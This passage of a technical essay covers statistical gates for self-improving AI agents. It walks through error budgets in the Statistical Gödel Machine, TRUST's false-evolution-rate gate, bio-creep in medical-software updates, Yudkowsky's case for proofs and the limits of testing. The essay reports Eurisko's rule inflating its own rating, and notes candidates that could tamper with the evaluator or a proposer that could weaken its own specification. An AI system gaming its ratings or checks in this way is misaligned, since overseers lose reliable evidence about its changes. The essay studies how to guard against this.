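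A designer can measure the damage from this reuse by keeping a second set of problems that the gate never uses. If the agent's measured gain is 12 points on the gate's problems and 4 on the reserved ones, most of the apparent progress was luck or overfitting. With 2,000 reserved problems and two versions whose results differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the gain on the reserved set is about 1 point. The check stays unbiased only while nobody acts on its result, because a designer who adjusts the loop and measures again is reusing the reserved set too.

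## How the risk of a false acceptance grows over a long chain of changes

Even if every candidate gets fresh test problems, each test carries a small risk of false acceptance, and the overall risk grows with the number of tests. A gate at the 5% level rejects a worthless candidate with probability 0.95. If it tests 100 worthless candidates and the results are independent, it rejects them all with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is 99.4%. That chance passes 50% at the 14th candidate.

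A stricter significance level only delays the problem. At 1%, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 tests is still 63%. The Gödel machine avoids this problem because its error rate per rewrite is zero.

### An error budget for the whole run

The designer can instead choose a limit $\delta$ for the whole run and divide it among the tests. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the run will include exactly 100 tests and $\delta$ is 5%, a level of 0.05% for each test is enough.

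An equal division requires the number of tests in advance. For a run with no planned end, the levels have to shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds $\delta$. Wu and colleagues give one such schedule for the $k$-th test:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, the sum over the first $K$ tests collapses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=\delta\Big[\Big(1-\tfrac12\Big)+\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\Big)+\dots+\Big(\tfrac1K-\tfrac1{K+1}\Big)\Big]=\delta\Big(1-\frac1{K+1}\Big)<\delta.$$

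With $\delta$ at 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The first test uses half of $\delta$, and the first nine together use nine tenths of it. Each test uses up its share whether or not the candidate passes.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine's theorem

Wu and colleagues build their framework, the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), on this budget. Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$-th candidate is no better than the incumbent at that time, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The theorem states that the probability of any false acceptance, over a run of any length, is at most $\delta$. It needs four conditions:

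- Each test is valid given everything that has happened so far. If $H_k$ holds, the probability of $A_k$ given the earlier history is at most $\alpha_k$. Fresh random test tasks, drawn after the evaluator has frozen both versions, satisfy this condition.
- The evaluator fixes $\alpha_k$ before seeing any results from test $k$, and the levels sum to at most $\delta$ in every possible run.
- Every test that the evaluator opens counts, including failed and interrupted ones. Restarting the program must not reset the counter.
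- Candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

The proof takes two steps. The earlier history fixes both versions, so it also fixes whether $H_k$ is true, although nobody knows the answer. The first condition then gives $\Pr(H_k\cap A_k)\le\mathbb{E}[\alpha_k]$. Adding up over all tests,

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Big)\le\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(H_k\cap A_k)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\alpha_k\Big]\le\delta.$$

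The tests don't have to be independent. The theorem holds even if the proposer studies every earlier result, as long as the next test uses new data.

A corollary about the system's utility over the run also assumes that the system changes only when the gate installs exactly the version it tested, and that the utility function stays the same throughout. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change raises utility and every rejection leaves it unchanged, so utility never falls. If the utility function changes between steps, the individual gains may not add up to an overall gain. For example, an agent could accept one prompt because it is better at algebra and the next because it is better at geometry, and finish worse at both.

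The theorem is also true of a gate that rejects everything, so it doesn't promise any progress.

Wu and colleagues claim no new statistics, and the approach is older than the Gödel machine. In the 1980s, Steven Minton and other researchers found that rules a planning program learned to speed itself up could slow it down, because checking the rules took more time than they saved. Two methods from the 1990s used statistical tests to guard against this. Russell Greiner's PALO algorithm moved from one version of a program to a neighbouring one only when tests on sampled problems showed with high confidence that the neighbour was better. It divided a total error probability among successive tests, so that with high probability every step was an improvement. Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong's COMPOSER likewise adopted a rule only after a sequential test showed a gain in expected utility.

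### How much more evidence later tests need

A betting test accepts a candidate when the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha_k$. With a stake of $\lambda$, the number of straight wins this takes is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\big(k(k+1)/\delta\big)}{\ln(1+\lambda)}.$$

The level falls roughly with the square of $k$, but the number of wins grows only with its logarithm. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the figures are:

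| Test number | Level | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 42 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests raises the number of wins required by about 11. A gate that tests every candidate separately at the 5% level requires eight wins. If the designer knew in advance that there would be exactly 1,000 tests, dividing the error budget equally would require 25 wins per test.

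Few candidates win every disagreement. One that wins three quarters of them would need about 130 disagreements at the 1,000th test, compared with about 23 at a fixed 5% level. If the two versions differ on a fifth of the tasks, that is 650 tasks instead of 115. This is feasible when running a task takes few resources, but it is far more than the 40 problems in ZayxShawn's experiments. Forty problems with eight disagreements wouldn't be enough to pass even the first test. When the amount of evidence per test is capped, the shrinking levels can eventually stop acceptances, as Wu and colleagues show for a class of such gates.

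### What the budget achieved in experiments

The main experiment in the September 2026 version of the SGM paper uses a small numerical task with known answers. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by Simpson's rule, which cuts each curve into intervals and fits a parabola to each piece. The program's utility is the share of areas it estimates to within a set tolerance. A candidate changes the number of intervals to one of seven settings. Wu and colleagues had computed every result beforehand, so they could tell exactly which acceptances were false.

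Each run had 40 rounds. A quick screen compared the two versions on eight randomly drawn curves. One policy accepted any candidate that passed the screen, while two others put it through a betting test on up to 1,024 further draws. At the looser tolerance, the averages over 2,000 runs were:

| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
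| Separate tests at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Error budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under screening, every run with a false acceptance included at least one harmful change. Screening alone still achieved most of the available gain. The budget gained two more points but used 8.9 times as many evaluations, and separate tests did as well as the budget with slightly fewer evaluations. At the tighter tolerance, none of the policies made an error and all three that accepted changes reached the same utility, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

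In a second experiment, which used a simulated mix of beneficial, worthless and harmful candidates, the budget did reduce errors. Over 40 rounds, 3.4–4.0% of runs with separate tests had a false acceptance, compared with 0.15–0.20% under the budget. Even the rate with separate tests is far below what the opening arithmetic would suggest, because only about 12 of the 40 candidates were worthless, fewer than four of those got through the screen, and the betting test passed each that did only about 1% of the time.

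Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of worthless changes, which do no harm on the measured tasks. But the budget also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.25, the average final utility was 1.25 under the budget and 1.30 with separate tests. When the largest gain was only 0.10, the figures were 0.03 and 0.12, so the budget eliminated three quarters of the progress. Separate tests were the better choice in these simulations, unless a worthless change does some harm that the utility doesn't measure.

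The same version of the paper withdraws certified status from earlier results. One was a 40-proposal run on an image-classification benchmark, in which the system had adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. Wu and colleagues recalculated a lower bound for the second change under plausible assumptions about the test. The measured gain was 0.606 on a normalised scale, but the bound lay between −0.34 and −0.23, too low to support acceptance. Wu and colleagues had also labelled changes as accepted in charts for another image benchmark and a simulated lunar lander, although the plotted bounds were below zero. They now treat all these results as exploratory.

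That leaves one certified update to a trained model, the image classifier accepted on 25,000 test images. The budget did not change either decision in that run, because the first candidate passed by a very large margin and the second would also have failed at the ordinary 5% level.

### Limiting the share of false acceptances

Under a familywise limit, one false acceptance in a thousand changes counts as a failure of the whole run. For prompt edits that are easy to undo, a designer may prefer to limit the false discovery rate. If that limit is 5% and the system accepts 100 changes, about five may be false acceptances.

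TRUST, the gate proposed by Gao and colleagues, controls a version of this rate. They count an acceptance as false only if it lowers utility by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. With $F$ such acceptances among $R$ in total, the false evolution rate is

$$\mathrm{FER}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

TRUST starts with a budget $q$ for this rate. If the system has already accepted $R_{t-1}$ changes, a test at level $\alpha_t$ uses up $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$ from the budget. A budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds gives each round 1%, so the first test has a level of 1%. After four acceptances, the same 1% allows a test at a level of 5%.

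The discount works because one more false acceptance matters less in a longer list. If the gate accepts a candidate in round $t$, the final list will have at least $R_{t-1}+1$ entries, so a false acceptance adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the false share. This happens with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so the expected addition is at most $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$. Summed over all rounds, these bounds can't exceed $q$.

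A language model allocates part of the remaining budget to each candidate, based on the proposed edit and earlier results. Poor allocations can waste the budget but can't exceed the limit. The benefit of the model's guidance is uncertain. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, each with a standard error of more than one percentage point.

### TRUST compared with stricter gates

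Gao and colleagues tested five gates on questions about Wikipedia articles, reading problems that involve calculation, and programming tasks, using two language models for each. The agents started with deliberately planted weaknesses. Every gate ran for 30 rounds on five random seeds, with up to 40 validation tasks per round from a pool of 200. A separate set of 300 tasks supplied the scores. Averaged over the six settings, the results were:

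| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Improvements accepted | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Familywise budget, Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Familywise budget, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is large, but not all of the acceptances counted were harmful, since some left the test score unchanged. TRUST's 2.78% comes entirely from two of its 30 runs.

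In round 17 of a programming run, the greedy rule accepted a harmful change. The agent had been stopping at the first program in a valid format, and the proposer's edit told it to stop once a program passed the first example in the problem. The edit helped on four of the 40 validation tasks and hurt on two, and the average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. On the 300 test tasks, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one test problem, the first example left out the hard case, and the edited agent wrote a program that handled only the easy one.

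TRUST scored 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule, but this difference is within the noise of five runs per setting. The greedy rule accepted half of the proposed improvements and later lost some of the gains, while TRUST accepted one in seven and kept nearly all of its gains. PACE, which limits errors only per candidate, had an even lower share of false acceptances than TRUST.

The two familywise gates did badly, but this is weaker evidence against familywise limits than it seems. Although Gao and colleagues gave the gates a very generous total error rate of 50%, they paired it with the general-purpose bounds. With 40 tasks, the Hoeffding gate needed a lead of 32 points in the first round and would have needed 52 in the thirtieth. At the same levels, a bet with $\lambda=0.5$ would need 6 straight wins in the first round and 14 in the last. A fairer test of the familywise target would have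 used the same kind of betting evidence as TRUST.

### Bio-creep

An error budget limits only how often the gate accepts changes that its rule is meant to reject. If the rule allows small losses, as a non-inferiority test does, the budget doesn't stop them from adding up. With a margin of half a percentage point, forty accepted changes that each lost just under that much would lower the mathematics agent's score from 60% to about 40%, and none would count as a false acceptance.

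The full 20-point loss is a worst case. A candidate that loses the whole margin passes a 5% test only one time in twenty. But with enough test tasks, most candidates that lose half the margin will pass, and forty of those would still add up to a loss of 10 points.

This kind of decline is called bio-creep, a name that comes from drug trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only algorithms that stayed fixed, but in 2019 it proposed letting companies agree on a protocol for future changes and then release updates without a new review.

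Their measures of quality were sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Even with the required improvement, a series of acceptable updates can lower both measures. Suppose the margin is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

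Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies:

| Policy | What a new version has to be acceptable against |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, so every update passes |
| Reset | The latest approved version |
| Baseline | The first approved version |
| BAC | Every earlier approved version, with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals |
| BABR | Every earlier approved version, with a limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements |
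| Fixed | No update ever passes |

In one simulation, the updates followed the alternating pattern just described. Bio-creep occurred consistently under the Reset policy, and both measures finished well below their starting values. BAC and BABR controlled bio-creep. In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline did worst and behaved much like approving everything, because once the software had improved, a much worse version could still seem acceptable compared with the original. Reset had the best average performance because it tested at a more lenient level than BAC and BABR.

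Comparing the new version with every approved version prevents both kinds of decline. For a single measure, barring test errors, the new version is at most one margin below the best version ever approved, so losses can't add up. The extra comparisons don't require a stricter significance level, because the gate tests the candidate against the oldest version first and moves on to the next only if it passes.

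BAC limits bad approvals within a moving window, which in the simulations covered 15 rounds with an allowance of 0.2 bad approvals. When a test leaves the window, its share of the allowance becomes available again. This keeps the gate from using up its allowance, but a run of 150 rounds could include about two bad approvals on average. With an infinite window, BAC would limit the chance of any bad approval over the whole run, as SGM does. Wu and colleagues credit BAC as a main forerunner.

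These guarantees assume that patients and data stay much the same. *Approval policies* suggests checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using BAC or BABR. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval methods that work when the data change.

### Whether TRUST's margin brings the problem back

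TRUST uses a non-inferiority test and compares each candidate only with the latest version, as the Reset policy does. The main experiments used a margin of 10 points, so the theorem guarantees that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. Five accepted changes that each lost 9 points would lose 45 points in total and still satisfy this guarantee. Gao and colleagues' bound on the final gain subtracts these tolerated losses, up to $\varepsilon$ per accepted change.

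In practice the margin did little harm at 10 points and a good deal at 15. On the Wikipedia questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results were:

| Margin (points) | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.3 |

With no margin, the gate accepted nothing. With 40 tasks per round, most of the gate's power came from the margin, because a tie counts as evidence that the candidate isn't much worse. This also helps explain the sudden change at 15 points. Suppose a candidate ties with the incumbent on all 40 tasks, in a late round when the gate has already used every task in the pool. If the budget is spread evenly, the candidate needs four earlier acceptances to pass with a 15-point margin and 18 with a 10-point margin. Each acceptance then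 makes the next test easier to pass.

Feng and colleagues anticipated this weakness, noting that a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable replacement for the other. BABR therefore earns extra budget only when a version is found to be strictly better than the previous benchmark, whereas TRUST earns it from every acceptance, including changes that make no difference. A long series of trivial rewordings would have the same effect as this switching, even if an agent's proposer didn't intend to exploit the rule.

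Both weaknesses have known remedies. TRUST could reward only proven improvements, and it could require each candidate to be acceptable against every version adopted so far. The second remedy would require running older versions on the new test tasks too, so after ten acceptances a candidate might need comparisons with eleven versions instead of one.

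## Rare catastrophic failures and the argument that only proof will do

The gates described so far rest on the assumption that the system can survive a false acceptance. But some changes could do permanent damage, for example by corrupting the code that represents the system's goals. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that test scores are an unsuitable basis for accepting such changes.

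The piece, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced a draft paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent approves successors that closely resemble it and share its goals, so the design repeats like a floor tile. Much of the paper deals with the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from proving that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. The post explains why anyone would want proofs.

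### A billion chances to fail

The argument has four premises:

- A self-improving system may modify itself a very large number of times. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky put the figure at a billion.
- Some of these modifications could cause a catastrophic failure, especially those that affect how the system represents or interprets its goals.
- A good average score on test problems leaves each such modification with some chance of catastrophe, on top of the chances the system took at earlier steps.
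- A proof adds no significant chance of this kind at each step, provided its axioms are true.

If each of $N$ modifications has an independent chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion modifications is 63%. If the chance per modification is one in a million, catastrophe is almost certain. Keeping the total risk to 1% requires a chance of about one in 100 billion per modification.

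A false axiom is a different sort of risk because every proof relies on the same axioms. If there is a 5% chance that one of the axioms is false, the risk from that source is at most 5%, no matter how many modifications follow.

Yudkowsky wrote that "something like mathematical reasoning may be appropriate" for particular types of self-modification at some stages of development, which is a narrower conclusion than that only proof will do. He expected the early stages to take place inside a computer chip, where events are close to deterministic, and he disclaimed any hope of absolute safety. The paper also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which modifications to make.

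### What a clean test record can show

The premise about testing depends on how much an evaluator can learn from never seeing a failure. Let one trial be a simulation of the whole period that a version would spend in use, and let $p$ be its chance of catastrophe in that period. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them go well is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which this is below 5%, which leaves

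$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Applied to Yudkowsky's argument with a total risk of 1%, the rule gives these requirements:

| Modifications in the run | Permitted chance per modification | Clean trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
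| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of trials by less than five. Demonstrating a lower failure rate can require far more trials, because the number grows in direct proportion to how rare the failure is.

Aircraft engineers had met this problem by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic faults in an airliner is one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 34 years.

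Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, but they found that this too required impractical amounts of testing. The other is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But an evaluator can't assume independence, and checking it at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

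Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, using Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, and the evaluator had almost no prior opinion about its failure rate, then under a standard model the probability that it survives another $s$ hours is $t/(t+s)$. It has only an even chance of running for another $t$ hours. An evaluator who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably run for a million must have believed something close to that before the test.

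These results limit what a clean record can prove, but they do not show that the system is dangerous. The actual risk also depends on how often the proposer produces a catastrophic fault and how often that fault appears in trials. Suppose the gate runs 10,000 trials on each candidate. Testing is then very good at removing common faults but nearly useless against faults that appear much less than once in 10,000 trials. The gate will almost never miss a fault that appears in one trial in a hundred. If the fault appears in one trial in 10,000, the candidate will pass 37% of the time, and if it appears in one in a million, the candidate will pass 99% of the time.

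### The exchange on LessWrong

In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, questioned the premise about testing. He wrote that many statistical methods can bring an error probability down to $10^{-100}$, and that this is as good as a proof. Yudkowsky asked what method could do this for a generic optimisation problem without trying $10^{100}$ examples. He allowed an exception for problems where each trial has, say, a 50% chance of exposing a faulty case. For example, each round of the Solovay–Strassen test for prime numbers has at least a 50% chance of exposing a number that isn't prime, so 333 rounds reduce the chance of missing it to below $10^{-100}$.

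Steinhardt replied that the answer depends on the guarantee one wants. An evaluator needs far fewer samples to show, with that much confidence, that two systems' average scores differ by at most 0.01. He was right. By Hoeffding's inequality, if scores run from 0 to 1 and both versions attempt the same tasks, 4.6 million tasks are enough for an error probability of $10^{-100}$, only 63 times as many as for an error probability of 5%.

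But rare disasters barely change an average. If one success in a million becomes a zero, the mean falls by 0.000001, far too little for this test to detect. Counting the disaster as a loss of a million points would make it matter to the mean, but it would also make the range of possible scores a million times wider. Hoeffding's bound would then require a trillion times as many tasks for the same accuracy in points. The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when the measured variance is low, but even it would require about a million times as many tasks once its range term dominates.

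Steinhardt also pointed out that a proof requires a problem to have structure, which statistical methods may be able to use too. For example, an engineer who knows that a controller fails only in icy conditions can test it mostly on ice and correct for the imbalance afterwards. This reduces the number of trials needed, but someone has to know where the failures are.

Jonah Sinick, another commenter, disputed that small risks at each step must add up to a large one. If the chances of critical failure at successive steps are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total is less than 2%. The chance at each step doesn't have to be negligible from the start, as long as it falls fast enough. A further commenter asked why it should fall, and how anyone would know that it had.

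Sinick's mathematics is sound, and an error budget uses the same idea. But it requires a very large number of trials when failures are rare. Suppose the designer allows a total risk of $\delta$ = 1% and allots $\delta/(k(k+1))$ of it to the $k$th modification, as Wu and colleagues do. By the rule of three, the first modification needs 600 trials without a failure, the tenth 33,000 and the thousandth 300 million. In the betting test for better average performance, the thousandth candidate needed only about four times as many straight wins as the first. The betting test needs fewer trials because a worthless edit loses half its disagreements, while a rare fault almost never shows up in a trial.

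Steinhardt's other proposal was to control the risk with a supermartingale, a random quantity that is never expected to rise, whatever has happened so far. Wei Dai asked which quantity he had in mind, and Benja Fallenstein supplied an example about a civilisation trying never to run out of resources. In terms of risk, let $M_k$ lie between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning catastrophe. If

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{k+1}\mid\text{history up to }k]\le M_k,$$

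Ville's inequality limits the chance that $M$ ever reaches 1 to $M_0$. The system can take risks as long as it expects to become safer in return. Starting from $M_0=1\%$, it could accept a modification with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe only if surviving would reduce its remaining risk to about 0.5%.

Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the goal without explaining how to make the condition true. Steinhardt answered that the restatement is useful because it suggests a rule for action, such as taking a risk only when the system expects to learn something that lowers later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying guarantees would come from. He thought statistical testing could supply them only if the tasks were independent draws from one distribution, because any change of context would break the guarantee.

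Another commenter replied that many tests don't need that assumption. The betting tests are an example, since each bet only has to be fair given what came before. Using them still requires a reason to believe that each new bet is fair, and using $M_k$ requires a similar justification. Nobody in the exchange proposed a quantity that an AI system could compute.

Yudkowsky also replied that even $10^{100}$ trials support a claim only as strong as the belief that real situations come from exactly the same distribution as the tests, down to the hundredth decimal place. This overstates the requirement. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. A modest mismatch therefore only multiplies the bound on the failure rate. The serious danger is a kind of situation that never appears in the tests. If one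 situation in a million in use is of this kind, no number of trials can bring the bound below one in a million.

### How proofs fail

Programs that have been proved correct can also fail. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported an error in a standard search routine he had written for the Java programming language. He had based it on a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had published with a proof of correctness. The routine finds the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. In lists of more than about a billion items, the sum can exceed the limit of Java's ordinary integers and become negative. The proof assumed that the computer's integers had no upper limit. The error stayed in Java's library for about nine years, and Bloch warned that most merge sorts contained it too. A Gödel machine with the same false axiom about its hardware could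 have installed the faulty routine with a valid proof.

A faulty specification can do as much harm as a false axiom. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most occurred where verified code relied on false assumptions about the unverified code it interacted with. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols.

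The strongest evidence in favour of proofs comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 compiler bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert silently produced wrong code. But they found that its formal model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The compiler sometimes exceeded that limit, and a separate tool caught the error.

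Hardware faults bring back a separate risk at each step. Intel's original Pentium processor had a design flaw that, by the company's estimate, gave an inaccurate answer to about one random division in nine billion. In 2021 Google engineers reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally miscalculated without any warning. A proof checker running on such a core could accept an invalid proof. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the axioms or specification are wrong and $\eta$ is the chance of a physical error that leads to a catastrophe at one step, the total risk over $N$ steps is at most

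$$\varepsilon+N\eta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\eta$ at one in a trillion, a billion modifications carry a total risk of at most 1.1%. Yudkowsky suggested proving that the code still works if any single instruction goes wrong, so a catastrophe would need two errors at once. Such a proof makes $\eta$ far smaller when errors are independent. It doesn't help with a design flaw like the Pentium's, because repeating the calculation would produce the same error.

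The constant $\varepsilon$ may also be larger than it looks. A system that searches millions of candidates for provable gains may find those that are provable only because an axiom is false, and these can appear to offer the largest gains. Requiring proofs still has the advantage that the main source of error doesn't grow with every step, but the whole run depends on one set of assumptions.

### Restoring an earlier version

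A system that keeps backups doesn't need every modification to be free of ordinary faults, as long as it can notice a fault and undo the change. Suppose one accepted edit in a hundred damages the mathematics agent, and its operator notices after three more edits and restores the old prompt. Over a long run, some edit will eventually damage the agent, but it will be impaired only about 3% of the time.

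Restoring earlier versions can also reduce catastrophic risk. If each of a billion modifications has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a catastrophe, and the operator stops and reverses 99% of these catastrophes in time, the chance of at least one going unstopped falls from 63% to 1%. The remaining risk still accumulates, and would reach 63% after 100 billion modifications. The 99% figure also needs evidence, which is hard to collect for failures that have never happened.

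Some failures do their damage before anyone can react. An agent with access to a bank account may transfer the money, and restoring the agent's old code doesn't bring the money back. Other failures damage the means of recovery. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, wrote its own rules of thumb and rated them by their usefulness. One rule earned a very high rating by listing itself as a creator of valuable discoveries that other rules had made. A system that used such ratings to decide what to undo would have kept that rule.

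A restored old version may also no longer suit current conditions. In late July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still contained an obsolete function. On 1 August incoming orders activated that function, and the server began sending millions of unintended orders to the market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because incoming orders now activated the obsolete function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

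Engineers can combine backups with proof. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, a complex, unverified controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over if the machine nears the edge of a safe region. The proof has to show that the simple controller can recover from anywhere inside that region. Engineers can start from equations of motion when the machine is an aircraft, but nobody has a comparable description of the states from which an agent that sends emails and runs code on other people's computers can recover.

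### Proving some properties and testing the rest

A system can require proof for the properties whose failure would be disastrous and use tests for the others. For example, a compiler optimisation must leave a program's results unchanged and should make it faster. A proof can show that the results are unchanged, but speed on a modern processor depends on so many details that it is easier to measure than to prove.

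STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken described in 2013, works this way on short pieces of machine code without loops. It makes random changes to the code and uses a few test inputs to discard candidates that give wrong answers. An automatic prover then checks that each promising candidate matches the original on every input. Finally, STOKE times the candidates that pass and keeps the fastest. On one routine used in encryption, the result ran 1.6 times as fast as the code that GCC, a standard compiler, produced at a high optimisation setting.

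The two kinds of error now have very different consequences. An unlucky timing measurement may lead the system to install slightly slower code, which a later measurement can correct. A wrong answer in an encryption routine could expose secrets, and the prover will reject a candidate that gives wrong answers, however much faster it measures.

Proofs also catch errors that go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. In 2015 Nuno Lopes and colleagues translated more than 300 optimisations from LLVM, a widely used compiler system, into a form that a program could check, and found that eight were wrong.

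Google DeepMind applied a similar division of labour to AI infrastructure in 2025. Its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for the company's AI chips. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same function. Changes to AlphaEvolve's search heuristics or a model's training procedure had no equivalent function to preserve, so they had to be judged by measured performance.

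The effort of writing proofs has limited this approach, and language models are reducing it. *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published in September 2025, tested whether models could turn formal specifications into code with a machine-checked proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a general proof assistant. On a narrower Dafny task, success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these figures probably understate what later models can do.

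The specification then becomes the weak point. *VERINA*, another benchmark from 2025, also tested models on writing specifications, and the best model wrote ones that were both correct and complete in only 51% of cases. A proposer that writes its own specification could, even by accident, make it too weak and then prove that its change meets it. The specification therefore has to come from outside the loop, or at least pass a review that the proposer can't influence.

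A self-improving agent could use proof to protect its statistical gate. Wu and colleagues' error budget is valid only if candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of tests. These protections depend on ordinary code and file permissions, so a designer can specify them precisely and try to prove that they hold. The agent would still have to test whether an edited prompt helps it solve more problems.

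The goals of a language model are much harder to protect in this way. Yudkowsky's main examples were changes to how a system represents or interprets its goals. In a language model, both depend on billions of numerical weights. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification of "interprets its goals as before" for such a network, so there is no theorem to prove. Designers can keep the weights fixed, limit what the system can do, or rely on tests that can't rule out rare failures.

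## How much evidence a small improvement needs, and what that does to speed

Changes that nobody can prove correct have to pass a test, and the test needs much more evidence as the improvements get smaller. This matters for predicting how quickly self-improving AI will advance. Some researchers expect such systems to improve faster and faster, while others think the work of checking each change would hold them back.

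### Why half the gain needs four times the evidence

Suppose the mathematics agent attempts the same $n$ problems with each of its two prompts. Let $\mu$ be the true gain and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the score difference on one problem. The measured gain has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as many problems. Detecting a gain half as large requires halving the error, so the required $n$ grows as $1/\mu^2$.

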